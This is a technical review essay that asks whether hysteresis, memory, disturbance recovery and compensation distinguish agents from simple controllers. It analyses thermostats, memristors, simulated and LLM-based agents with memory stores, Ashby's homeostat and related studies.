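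The adaptive memristor adds two slow adjustments to the voltage. It multiplies the outside signal u by an amplitude A and adds a bias b, so that V = A·u + b. The bias follows

db/dt = γ·(η* − η̄),

where η̄ is a running average of the state, η* a target for it and γ a positive constant. The amplitude responds in a similar way to the variability of the state. The bias equation describes an ordinary feedback controller. Part of what lifts the memristor from Class II to Class III is therefore a mechanism much like the one the hierarchy is meant to rank below agents.

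Two further measurements support the ranking. In one, the experimenters swept the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in overlapping windows of about 4 seconds. The plain memristor's gain settled to a constant, while the adaptive memristor's gain rose clearly after 30 to 40 seconds. In the other, they drove the devices with a square wave and measured how long the output lagged behind each change of sign. The delay was zero for the thermostatic switch, small and constant for the plain memristor, and steadily growing for the adaptive memristor.

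### Whether the rule or the state is changing

These measurements detect slow change, which is not always a change in the device's rule. Kagan and colleagues plotted their loops over the last 50 seconds of a 130-second run. If a device with a fixed rule had a hidden offset that approached its final value with a time constant of 100 seconds, 45% of the offset's change would remain at 80 seconds and 27% at 130 seconds. The loop would therefore drift even though nothing in the device was adapting. A longer run would reveal this particular cause of drift.

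An ordinary light bulb is harder to exclude from Class III, for the same reason as the two-threshold thermostat when the threshold in use counts as part of the rule. Current heats the filament, which raises its resistance and changes how much current the next voltage will drive. The bulb is in Class III if resistance is part of the rule, and in Class II if temperature is a state and a fixed law relates resistance to it.

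The same redescription works for every system in Class III. For the adaptive memristor, one can put η, A, b and the running averages into a single list z. The equations that update the list never change, so the device follows a fixed rule,

z(t+1) = F(z(t), I(t)),

acting on a larger state.

Kagan and colleagues do not call the adaptive memristor an agent, since Class III is only a necessary condition. But whether a system meets a necessary condition should not depend on how an observer describes it. If an observer may describe a brain as fixed physical laws acting on an enormous state, the brain falls into Class II and fails the condition. One repair would be to fix the division between parameters and state beforehand, for instance by counting whatever a manufacturer or a training run sets as parameters, and then check whether the system's own activity changes them in use. A network with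 frozen weights would still fail, however much memory it had, and a thermostat that adjusted its own thresholds after each cycle would pass.

### A slow state offered as a perspective

Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, puts more weight on hysteresis. The paper proposes that direction-dependent hysteresis in a slow internal variable is a measurable signature of something like a perspective. Pae uses "perspective" to mean the standing orientation that makes the same glass of water appear sufficient to one person and lacking to another.

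The simulated agent has a fast internal state z, which encodes its current observation and last action, and a slow state g of 12 numbers. Both influence its choice of action. The policy's learning signal does not alter g, which is shaped only by learning to predict the next observation and by a penalty on abrupt change. The policy receives no outside reward and learns to avoid actions that lead to large prediction errors.

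The agent moves through a grid of three zones that differ only in observation noise (0.6, 0.3 and 0.05). After 200 training episodes of 240 steps, it spent nearly all its time in the quietest zone. Pae then swapped the noise levels of the two outer zones every 40 steps, alternating between the original arrangement (regime A) and its mirror image (regime B), and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. A score derived from g rose gradually after each change from A to B and fell gradually after each change back. The randomness of the agent's choices, measured as entropy, fluctuated quickly and differed little between the two directions.

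A leaky average would produce much the same curves. The paper's update rule for the slow state is

g ← (1 − d)·g + d·h,

where h is the output of a small recurrent unit and d sets how quickly g follows it. To see what this smoothing does alone, suppose that d is 0.05 and that h is simply −1 in regime A and +1 in regime B. Once the alternation has settled down, g climbs from −0.77 to +0.77 in the 40 steps after a change to B, crossing zero after about 11, and makes the reverse journey after a change to A. These curves are exact mirror images. A real difference in shape would need another cause, but the input could supply one, since the trained agent prefers one side of the grid.

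The scoring method also favours the result. Pae projects the 12 numbers onto the difference between their averages in the two regimes, which is the direction in which the regimes differ most on average. The entropy of the policy is a single number, so it offers no similar choice of direction. The paper does not include the fair baseline, which is a leaky average of the same observations, scored by the same projection.

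Holding the regime constant would be more informative. After 200 steps in regime B, a leaky average with d at 0.05 keeps less than one part in 20,000 of its earlier value. If g still depended on the previous regime, the recurrent unit would have to be storing the difference more durably. Varying how often the regime changes would also help. Pae announces runs with changes every 20 and 80 steps but reports curves only for 40, and leaves direct interventions on g to future work. Even a durable difference would be a weak signature of perspective, because the two-threshold thermostat also shows a durable difference.

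### The cost of regulation on the way up and down

Ziegler (2026), in *When Regulation Has Memory*, applied a more deliberate version of the loop test to a simulated agent that regulates its own uncertainty. The agent's state is a list of 16 complex numbers, which random disturbances alter at every step. A controller computes an entropy S from the state as a measure of uncertainty, compares it with a target S*, and adjusts a gain μ that sets how strongly the agent stabilises itself:

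μ(next) = μ + α·(rate of change of S) + β·(S − S*).

The program keeps μ between 0.001 and 1. Over 30,000 steps, the target rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and came back down, with no reset at the top. Averaged over 30 runs, the gain was clearly higher on the way up than on the way down at the same target, so it did not depend only on the present target. This hysteresis loop had the same orientation in eight of nine combinations of disturbance strength and starting gain, and nearly vanished in the ninth.

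A lag in the controller would produce a loop with this orientation. A higher target permits more uncertainty, so it requires less stabilisation. A controller that responds late would therefore have too much gain while the target is rising and too little while it is falling. The controller is also slow compared with the ramp. With β at 0.0002, an uncertainty 0.1 above target adds 0.00002 to the gain at each step through the error term. Raising the gain by 0.1 this way would take 5,000 steps, a third of the upward ramp.

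All the runs used the same ramp speed, so they cannot separate lag from lasting hysteresis. Each run also made only one circuit, so part of the gap may be left over from the arbitrary starting gain, which a second circuit would check. Repeating the ramp at a tenth of the speed, or holding the target at 0.30 after approaching it from each side, would show whether the agent can settle in more than one way at the same target.

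Ziegler also tested timing, with the controller acting before each disturbance arrived in half of the runs and afterwards in the other half. Acting afterwards required more gain on average in all nine conditions. In eight of them, at least 93% of the matched pairs of runs showed the difference, and in the ninth 63% did. This is unsurprising given the model's design, because a controller that acts first reduces the incoming disturbance from η to η·(1 − μ), while one that acts second lets it in at full strength. Still, the comparison shows that two systems can reach similar internal states with different amounts of gain. The coherence gap, a measure of how the state is organised, also traced loops but differed much less consistently between the two orders.

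### Memory that separates different futures

A memory that fades can still help a system with what comes next, and that matters more here than how long the memory lasts. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies learning systems that cannot see everything relevant to their task. Such systems often keep a window of recent observations, but learning becomes impractical as the window grows. The paper replaces the window with running averages in which older observations gradually fade, and proves that in certain environments a system can then learn from significantly fewer examples.

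Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that doing well enough on some tasks makes predictive memory unavoidable. The theorem uses bets. A test specifies a sequence of actions and an event, and the system bets on whether the event will follow those actions. If V is the probability that the system's bet wins and V* the probability for the best possible bet, the regret is

1 − V/V*.

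A regret of zero means that the system bet as well as anyone could have, given the history.

Take two histories that end in the same observation. After the first, the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the second at most ½ − γ, so the best bets are opposite. A system whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way both times. It may choose at random, but its probabilities of betting wrongly after the two histories then add up to 1. Betting wrongly for certain would give a regret of at least

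c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ),

and a smaller chance of betting wrongly reduces this in proportion. The average regret over the pair is therefore at least c(γ)/2. If the evaluation draws such a pair, together with a test that separates it, a fraction q of the time, then

average regret ≥ q·c(γ)/2.

A system with lower regret than this must distinguish between at least some of those histories. The proof does not assume that the system is optimal or deterministic, and it does not show how the memory works. Nayebi uses the same method to show when an observer can recover a model of the environment from behaviour.

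The two-threshold thermostat is a small example. In an ordinary cycle, the room passes 20 °C while warming with the heater on and reaches 21 °C ten minutes later. In a second history, the room warms to 20.9 °C before someone opens a window. The heater stays on, but the room cools by 0.1 °C a minute, reaching 20 °C after nine minutes and 19 °C after another ten. At 20 °C, the reading and the switch position are the same in both histories, and the thermostat stores nothing else.

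Now suppose we attach a device that must bet on whether the room will be above 20 °C in ten minutes if the heater stays on. There is a one-in-ten chance that someone opens or closes the window straight away and reverses the trend, so the probability of "above" is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second. This gives γ = 0.4 and c(γ) ≈ 0.89. If the two histories are equally common and this is the only test, a device that has only the reading and the switch position has an average regret of at least 0.44. Always betting "above" achieves this minimum, since it wins half the time, while the best bets given the history would win nine times in ten.

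A leaky average of the temperature would solve the problem. With a time constant of 10 minutes, the average is about 19.5 °C at the end of the first history and about 20.3 °C at the end of the second. Comparing it with the current reading shows whether the room has been warming or cooling, which lets the device win nine bets in ten. On this task, the fading average is more useful than the thermostat's permanent bit, although only the bit counts as strict hysteresis.

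The thermostat does not need the extra memory to do its job. At 20 °C with the heater on, its rule is to leave the heater on after either history. The difference between the histories would matter to a controller that could also shut the window or warn the household. Nayebi stresses that a memory is necessary only relative to a family of tasks, since no theorem can show that a system must distinguish histories if the tasks never require it to.

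A corollary extends the theorem to environments that change regime. If the same bet is clearly good in one regime and clearly bad in another, and the last observation does not reveal which regime is in force, low regret requires a memory of the regime. Nayebi compares lasting variables of this kind to emotions that influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that they involve feeling. The corollary also suggests a better test of Pae's agent. An experimenter could pair moments from regimes A and B that have the same current observation, then test whether g supports better bets than the observation alone about which outer zone will be quieter. If it did, g would carry predictive memory of the regime, whether or not it showed hysteresis. A heating control that switches to a summer setting after a week of warm weather also tracks a regime, and it needs only a leaky average and a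 threshold to do so.

Another corollary concerns two systems that come arbitrarily close to zero regret on the same tests. Nayebi shows that if the tests can expose every difference that matters for the best bets, and neither system remembers more than those bets need, their memories on the histories covered must be the same up to relabelling. So if one system is a plain controller and the other an agent, examining what they remember for these tests will not show which is which.

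## Neural networks with an added memory store

In ordinary use, a language model's weights do not change, and the network stores nothing between calls. Its apparent memory comes from an ordinary program around it, which saves text after one call and sends some of it back with a later one.

### How stored text reaches a frozen network

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes three places where a language model's memory can be stored. The weights hold what the network learned in training. The context window holds the text the network is processing in the current call. An external store, such as a folder of files or a database, holds text that may enter the context window later. Engineers can also add facts to the weights by further training, but these facts are hard to find, delete or update. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), this is why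 most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary chat, in which the program keeps the whole conversation. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes each turn as

(message, history) → (response, updated history).

The user sees only the message and the response. The history grows with every turn, while the context window holds perhaps 200,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). When the window fills up, the program compacts the history. In Waites's version, a second program pauses the agent, copies out its context, has a language model summarise it, replaces the context with the summary and lets the agent resume. The program copies any documents that someone has pinned back word for word, but anything else the summary omits is lost. Waites gives the example of a user who mentions a gambling problem and then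 talks about sport for four hours. If the summary keeps only the sport, the chatbot may later offer betting tips.

The network has no other access to its past. When Waites asked an agent that had just been compacted whether it had experienced compaction, the agent said no. It answered correctly once the program added a count of compactions to its input.

An external store also needs a rule for choosing what to retrieve. In a 2023 design by Park and colleagues, which *Time and Space* (2026) summarises, the program records observations with timestamps and retrieves them by recency, importance and relevance. The retrieved text is then added to the prompt, so the network receives it as more input. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), for example, the program appends lessons from similar past tasks to the agent's standing instructions, under a heading with an instruction to treat them as guidance.

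Stored memories may no longer match what happened. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a case in which a newly written memory recorded a woman's plan for an academy as something she was already building. When a system repeatedly rewrote its stored memories, errors about when events happened, and about whether they were planned or real, became much more common. The paper also varied a single memory while keeping its position and the surrounding text fixed. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points in three language models. Removing the memory raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that required it.

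### The network or the whole system

A frozen network on its own responds to the same input in the same way regardless of what it processed earlier, apart from any randomness in choosing words. The full system, which includes the network, its memory store and the surrounding program, can respond differently depending on its past. A report that "the model" remembered or drifted is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the experimenters tested the network alone or the full system.

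*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean the complete deployed system, and its experiment shows why that choice matters. The researchers gave an AI coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, but set it no task. Thirteen copies explored for 30 hours each. Every hour, the program reset the island and the assistant's session, so only the assistant's files survived. The researchers then gave four one-hour tasks to these agents and to 13 otherwise identical ones with empty memory files. On one task, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the agents that started with empty files. Both groups had the same weights, so the difference must have come from the files.

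Cloos and colleagues then edited the files. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. With that note, it built an average of six five-block towers in an hour. After the experimenters erased every mention of the technique, it built two, which is all that the island's original 12 blocks allow, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the experimenters erased that note. They edited only three agents' files, with five runs per task, but the effects were specific enough to connect individual notes with particular skills.

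Whether these agents changed their policy depends on whether the system includes the files that hold their notes. If the system is only the network, the notes are part of its input and its policy stayed the same throughout. If the system includes the files, its policy did change, because it responded to the same island differently after 30 hours. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second matches what the experimenters observed from outside.

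### An edited self-description, later restored

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description after an edit also restores its earlier behaviour. The original emphasised careful reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty, while the edited version emphasised concise, decisive answers with few caveats. With the edited version in place, the agent repeatedly encountered users who preferred speed and confidence, and it decided whether to store each interaction. Tallam then restored the original description and left the stored notes unchanged.

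The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The test had five ambiguous tasks: rolling out a security patch with incomplete data, handling a suspicious payment, advising on what to say about a data breach, approving a vendor's contract, and deploying an urgent software fix. A larger model, gpt-4.1, judged the answers. The "trait" score measured how strongly an answer showed the concise, decisive style of the edited description.

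| Condition | Description | Stored notes | Trait | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Present | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | Present | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained after restoration was

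(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam calls this a hysteresis ratio. It shows dependence on the past, though the experiment did not test how long the effect lasts.

Five tasks is a very small sample. If the judge gave each answer one whole-number score, as the averages suggest, changing a single score by one point would move the ratio by 0.04, so the second decimal means little. Eliminating the residual would take a total change of 17 points across the five answers, so scoring noise is unlikely to explain all of it. A more serious weakness is that the judge came from the same model family as the agent, and any bias it had would affect every score.

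The result also has a plain explanation in the network's input. The notes recorded that users wanted fast, confident answers, while the restored description asked for caution, and the network, given both, produced something in between. Nothing else could have carried the effect, because the network keeps nothing between calls. Tallam points out that restoring the description and also clearing the memory would send exactly the same input as the baseline.

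A thermostat with a log of past requests could do the same. Suppose its target temperature is the dial setting when the log is empty, and otherwise a weighted average, with 32% of the weight on the dial and 68% on the logged requests. With an empty log, setting the dial to 20 °C gives a target of 20 °C, and setting it to 25 °C gives a target of 25 °C. If users then log several requests for 25 °C, the target stays at 25 °C. Turning the dial back to 20 °C lowers the target only to 23.4 °C. These four targets match the four trait scores, apart from a constant difference of 18. The weights were chosen to produce that match, so the example shows only that a very simple mechanism is sufficient.

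The experiment also lacks an important comparison, in which the agent has the same conversations under its original description. The users' preferences might have produced similar notes without the edit, in which case the residual would come from those preferences.

Tallam followed this with a pilot on two other small models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three random seeds. Tallam converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the baseline answer, rather than having a model judge it. On average, the restored agents' answers were 0.78 and 0.80 times as far from baseline as those of the agents with both the edit and the memory.

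These figures are not a replication, because the pilot used a different kind of memory. It replaced the notes that the agent had chosen to store with a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. Given the same 50 items, an agent whose description had never changed would receive exactly the same input as the restored agent. The edit therefore left no trace for the ratio to measure. Distance from the baseline also does not show whether an answer resembles the edited style. With gpt-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 1,580 characters at baseline to 575 after restoration, perhaps because the stored answers were short. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot does not establish memory as the cause, and plans a larger study that includes irrelevant filler text of matching length.

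Other 2026 studies of drift differ in how well they handle this problem. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) first puts meaningless filler, spaces or punctuation before a question to check that its measure stays near zero, and disclosures such as a bereavement to check that it responds to something important. It then tests irrelevant personal details, such as the user's age. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 long coding sessions, comparing 23 models on one of them, and found that even leading models can drift from their usual style. It defines drift as a change relative to matched contexts, without assuming that a model has a lasting identity. *MicroVerse* (2026) studies simulated agents that rewrite their own identity profiles while resources are scarce. It has not yet run the comparison without scarcity, so it cannot show whether scarcity causes the changes or whether profiles drift anyway as agents keep rewriting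 them.

### Information that is present but does not decide the action

Tallam interprets the result using a formal account of identity over time from Perrier and Bennett's *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which Tallam's paper misattributes to Schneider and colleagues. Perrier and Bennett describe an agent's state as its current context, its store, its on/off policy settings and the documents it has just retrieved. They call a part of the agent's identity, such as a commitment to privacy, active only if it is present in a form that can affect the next computation. A privacy rule that is in the store but has not been retrieved is therefore not active.

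Perrier and Bennett then distinguish two ways an identity can be present over a stretch of time. Suppose an agent's prompt contains its name at the first step, its role at the second and its privacy rule at the third. The agent would correctly answer a question about each if asked at the right step, but it would never have all three available when it acted. Their weak persistence score is the fraction of stretches in which every part of the identity appears at some step. The strong score is the fraction in which all the parts appear together at one step. If one rule is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps, the weak score is 1 and the strong score is 0 for stretches of at least two steps. The paper is theoretical, and Perrier and Bennett do not measure either score on a working agent.

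Tallam suggests that the restored agent had the parts of its original identity but not their joint presence. That does not fit the definitions well, because the restored description was in the prompt when the agent answered the test questions, so its parts were active together. The answers still followed the description poorly because the agent's notes pushed it towards different answers. An agent can therefore have a high strong score without its identity controlling its behaviour. A high score is not evidence of agency either, since a two-threshold thermostat has its thresholds and switch position available at every decision and would score 1.

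### What removing a memory can separate

In Tallam's agent, only the store could change. The spiking agent in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* had a store of episodes and also connections that changed with experience. When an action led to delayed harm, a learning rule adjusted the decoders, the connections through which a group of neurons predicted future harm. The paper's general rule for such learning is

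change in slow parameters = η · ownership · agency · salience · φ,

where η is the learning rate and φ the direction of the update. The other three factors represent whether the event belonged to the agent, whether its own action caused the event and how much the event mattered. If any of them is zero, the agent learns nothing from the event. A decision rule that the experimenter had fixed then weighed predicted harm against immediate comfort.

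The experiment used 50 random seeds. With its episodes available, the agent made the self-preserving choice at a rate of 0.96. After the experimenter cleared the episodes and let the neural activity die away, the rate was 0.92, a retained fraction of about 0.96 (0.92/0.96). Resetting the decoders as well reduced the rate to zero. The rate was also zero in a simulated world where the tempting action did no harm, so the choice depended on the action being harmful.

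A second experiment in the paper, with a simpler agent and 40 seeds, compared two versions that were equally good at detecting the effects of their own actions, one of which had slow learning switched off. While their episodes were available, both avoided the harm every time, so their choices did not show which version had slow learning. After the experimenter removed the episodes, the version with slow learning still avoided the harm every time, and the version without it never did.

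Removal tests can therefore help to distinguish three sources of behaviour.

| Source of the behaviour | Store emptied | Learned connections also reset | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Lost | Lost | Building extra towers with the help of a note |
| Changed disposition | Kept | Lost | The spiking agent's avoidance of harm |
| Fixed rule | Kept | Kept | A thermostat's response to cold |

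A thermostat that permanently adjusts its own threshold also belongs in the middle row, so a system doesn't have to be an agent to be placed there. The collapse to zero in the spiking experiment shows where the learned avoidance was stored. Only the other controls, such as the harmless world, can provide evidence that the avoidance came from the agent's own experience.

Emptying a store can also be uninformative. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested robot systems that turn images and instructions into movements. In a version of the shell game, the robot succeeded on 86.5% of second attempts after its records of the first were cleared, which could mean that it ignored the records or that it did not need them. In other tests, tampering with memory affected behaviour, but substituting a different fact had no clearly greater effect than substituting the same fact, so there was no clear sign that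 the systems used the particular fact stored.

Swapping the memory while keeping the current input fixed is a more direct test. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) used a task in which a robot lifts a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same one. When it has to choose, both trays are empty, and the camera image, the robot's position and the instruction are the same whichever tray the block came from. They gave a frozen policy the memory from one history and then from the other. The action changed in all 64 pairs of histories, but it favoured the correct tray only 73% of the time. The choice was correct for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In another task, swapping the memories changed the movement in all 24 pairs but did not change the choice of tray in any of them.

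The stored content had a much clearer effect over longer stretches of behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a robot's history with one that pointed to the opposite tray, two different policies each went to the wrong tray in all 48 trials. They also tested restoring memory in a task where the robot swaps two blocks. When they cleared its memory partway through, it succeeded in 6 of 36 trials. Putting back a single 4,096-byte record from before the interruption raised this to 20 successes, compared with 26 when they left the memory intact.

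A similar swap would improve Tallam's experiment. Two copies of the agent could have the same conversations with users, one with the original description and the other with the edited version. The experimenter would then give both copies the original description and the same test tasks, and exchange their notes. If the decisive style moved to the other copy along with the notes, the store would contain the effect of the edit. If both sets of notes produced the same style, the users' preferences would be enough to explain it.

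## Recovery after a disturbance

Returning to an earlier state after a disturbance is weak evidence of agency, because even a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. Since the 1940s, philosophers and engineers have tried to work out what else a recovery must involve to count as pursuing a goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) identifies two properties underlying most of these attempts. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon hunting over a field is both, since it can start from anywhere in the field and changes course when its prey swerves.

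Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used persistence to deny that the knee-jerk reflex is goal-directed, even though a programme controls it. The marble is plastic, but whether it is also persistent depends on whether rolling back counts as a compensating change. The two-threshold thermostat is clearly both plastic and persistent. It brings a room at 16 °C or 25 °C back into its range, and it runs the heater for longer when someone leaves a window ajar.

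The two criteria also exclude some systems that seem to have goals. A machine with badly tuned feedback, for example, may keep overshooting its target and never settle on it. Dropping the requirement of success causes a different problem, which Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its crouching is as consistent with the goal of catching a bird as with that of catching a mouse.

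Tugby argues that the most obvious conditionals one could offer in reply, such as "the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared", either face counterexamples or become empty. Suppose a thermostat has a faulty fuse that blows whenever the room drops below 19 °C. On a warm day, it is false that the heater would come on if the room cooled, although the control mechanism is the same as in a working thermostat. Adding "under normal conditions" helps only if someone can define normal conditions without mentioning the goal.

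### Compensation between independent variables

Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a more exact criterion in 1950, which he called directive correlation. It relates an earlier event C, a later condition E of the surroundings, the system's response R at that later time, and an outcome G. E and R are directively correlated with respect to G if different values of C would have produced different pairs of E and R, and each of those pairs would lead to G but mismatched pairs would not. In a heated room, C could be how far someone opens a window, E the heat that escapes, R the heat that the heater supplies, and G a temperature near 20 °C. A wide opening with a lot of heating leads to G, as does a narrow opening with a little. Swapping the two amounts of heating would leave the room too cold in the first case and too hot in the second.

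Some old clock pendulums satisfy this definition without any feedback. A pendulum one metre long can combine 2.71 metres of steel rod, which expands downward, with 1.71 metres of brass rod, which expands upward. If the air warms by 10 °C, each metal expands by about a third of a millimetre, so the pendulum stays the same length and the clock keeps time. The temperature is C, the expansion of the steel is E and the expansion of the brass is R. The pendulum has no part that detects errors, and if someone files down a rod, it does not correct the change.

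Nagel endorsed Sommerhoff's general approach and stressed that the compensating variables must be independent, by which he meant that no known law of nature ties their values together. This excludes the marble, because its distance from the centre determines the force that pulls it back. The thermostat passes because a heater can be on or off at any room temperature; someone could, for example, turn it on by hand on a hot day. The pendulum also passes, because someone could warm the brass alone.

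The condition depends on what counts as a law. Gravity pulls the marble back only because of the shape of the bowl, and the marble would roll off an upturned bowl. Electricity turns the heater on only because of the wiring. An observer who excludes the marble but not the thermostat treats the shape of the bowl as part of the law and the wiring as an arrangement that could have been different. Known laws also change. In a passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel notes that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He accepts that the classification is relative to current knowledge.

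### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from changes to its own wiring. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared its appearance to four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had designed.

Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's angle. The current passes through coils in the other units and turns their magnets, which changes the currents they send back. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* writes this as

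ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ,

where xᵢ is the angle of magnet i, ẋᵢ its speed and ẍᵢ its acceleration. The weight aᵢₖ sets the strength and direction of unit k's effect on unit i, h is a constant, and the term with j represents friction. With some weights, the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a push. With others, the smallest movement grows until the magnets swing far to one side.

A second mechanism changes the weights. Ashby treated the magnets' angles as essential variables, the machine's counterpart to quantities, such as body temperature, that an animal must keep within limits to survive. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to the next of its 25 positions. Each position sets different weights, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until a set of weights brings the magnet back within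 the limit. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

In one trial, the operator reversed a connection, and the machine went through three settings before a fourth restored stability. In another, the operator joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication Ashby had not considered when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped to new settings, and the machine became stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine lost stability, so the new settings worked only while the magnets were joined.

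Di Paolo (2006) describes this design as double feedback. One loop runs between the system and its surroundings, and the other runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern the first loop. The second loop is an on/off controller, like a thermostat. It changes the weights while a magnet is out of bounds and otherwise leaves them alone. It does not predict anything or keep a record of which settings worked before.

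The search can also be slow. Suppose each unit has a one-in-two chance of getting a suitable setting, and all the units need one at the same time. The search then takes an average of 2ⁿ trials for n units, which is 16 for four units and more than a million for 20. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle found in simulations that adding units lengthened the time the machine took to settle.

The homeostat belongs in the third class of Kagan and colleagues' classification, because its output changes its rule. It fails the stricter requirement that norms arise from within, because Ashby chose the 45° limit and nothing happens to the machine if a magnet stays beyond it, except that the switch keeps stepping. The homeostat is therefore a better null model than the thermostat for any network that recovers from damage to its structure.

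### Powers's test for the controlled variable

In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) argues that organisms act to control what they perceive. This suggests a way to find out what a system is controlling, called the test of the controlled variable (*The Psychologist*). An experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs that quantity, and calculates how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it changes much less than that, and the system's actions account for the difference, the guess was probably right. Otherwise the experimenter tries another quantity.

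The heater in the earlier example normally runs a third of the time. Suppose someone opens a window, which cools the room by an extra 0.05 °C a minute. If the heater kept to its old schedule, the room would be 3 °C colder after an hour. Instead, the heater now runs two-thirds of the time, and the temperature keeps cycling between 19 and 21 °C. The room's average temperature has barely changed, so the thermostat appears to control it.

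A further disturbance shows that this guess was slightly wrong. If someone puts a warm lamp beside the thermostat, the room gets colder while the thermostat's reading stays in range. The thermostat controls its own reading, and it controls the room's temperature only when the reading matches it. The same method could help with Scheffler's cat. An experimenter could move a toy mouse and a toy bird and see which one the cat follows.

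The test identifies a goal without assuming that the system is an agent, but for the same reason it cannot show that the system is one. A thermostat passes, and even the marble seems to pass if the experimenter forgets to include gravity when predicting where a push would send it.

### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats recovery as a matter of degree. An optimising system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint always considers the whole system, such as a team of builders with their materials and the site. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate also qualifies, because it reaches the same answer even if someone overwrites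 the estimate while the program is running.

Colliding billiard balls do not recover from a disturbance, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not recover either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back water that is already outside.

A ball in a valley counts, but only as a weak case. Flint compares it with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball when it is alone, but a capable robot can lift it over. The system with the robot is more robust in that it withstands more kinds of disturbance.

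Robustness is not a good measure of agency. Changing a single bit in a robot's memory might disable it, whereas a tree can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down to the base. Yet Flint classes the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. Under the heading "attractors as boring optimization", *Defining optimization* raises the related difficulty that most definitions count very simple systems with attractors as optimisers, though people usually have something more impressive in mind.

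Flint also proposes two other measures, duality and retargetability. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it optimises. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent. It separates the robot from the ball, but a thermostat is also retargetable, because turning its dial changes its target.

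### What the disturbance acts on

Recording which part of the system each disturbance affects is more informative than counting disturbances. The table does this for the two-threshold thermostat in the same room.

| Part disturbed | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room drops to 16 °C | The room returns to its normal range |
| Sensor | The thermometer reads 3 °C too high | The room stays between 16 and 18 °C |
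| Actuator | The heater loses half its power | The room recovers, but warming from 19 to 21 °C takes 80 minutes instead of 20 |
| Actuator | The heater loses more than two-thirds of its power | The heater stays on while the room gets colder |
| Internal structure | The upper threshold slips to 25 °C | The room swings between 19 and 25 °C |

The thermostat corrects errors in the room's temperature but not errors in its own reading or rule, because it has nothing to check them against. Spare parts would be enough to correct some of these errors. For example, with three thermometers and a rule that uses the middle reading, one faulty thermometer would do little harm. Recovery from sensor or structural damage is therefore better evidence than recovery of a state such as room temperature, but only if redundancy and random search cannot explain it. After damage, some robots go further and relearn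 how their bodies move.

### Patterns that regrow

A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network. Each cell's state is a list of numbers. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) gives the update rule as

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + f_θ(Xᵢ(t)),

where xᵢ is the state of cell i, Xᵢ collects the states in its neighbourhood, and θ stands for the weights that all the cells share. A random mask determines which cells update at each step. In the "Growing Neural Cellular Automata" model, which *EngramNCA* (2025) describes, such a grid learned to grow a complex image from a single seed and to regenerate it after damage.

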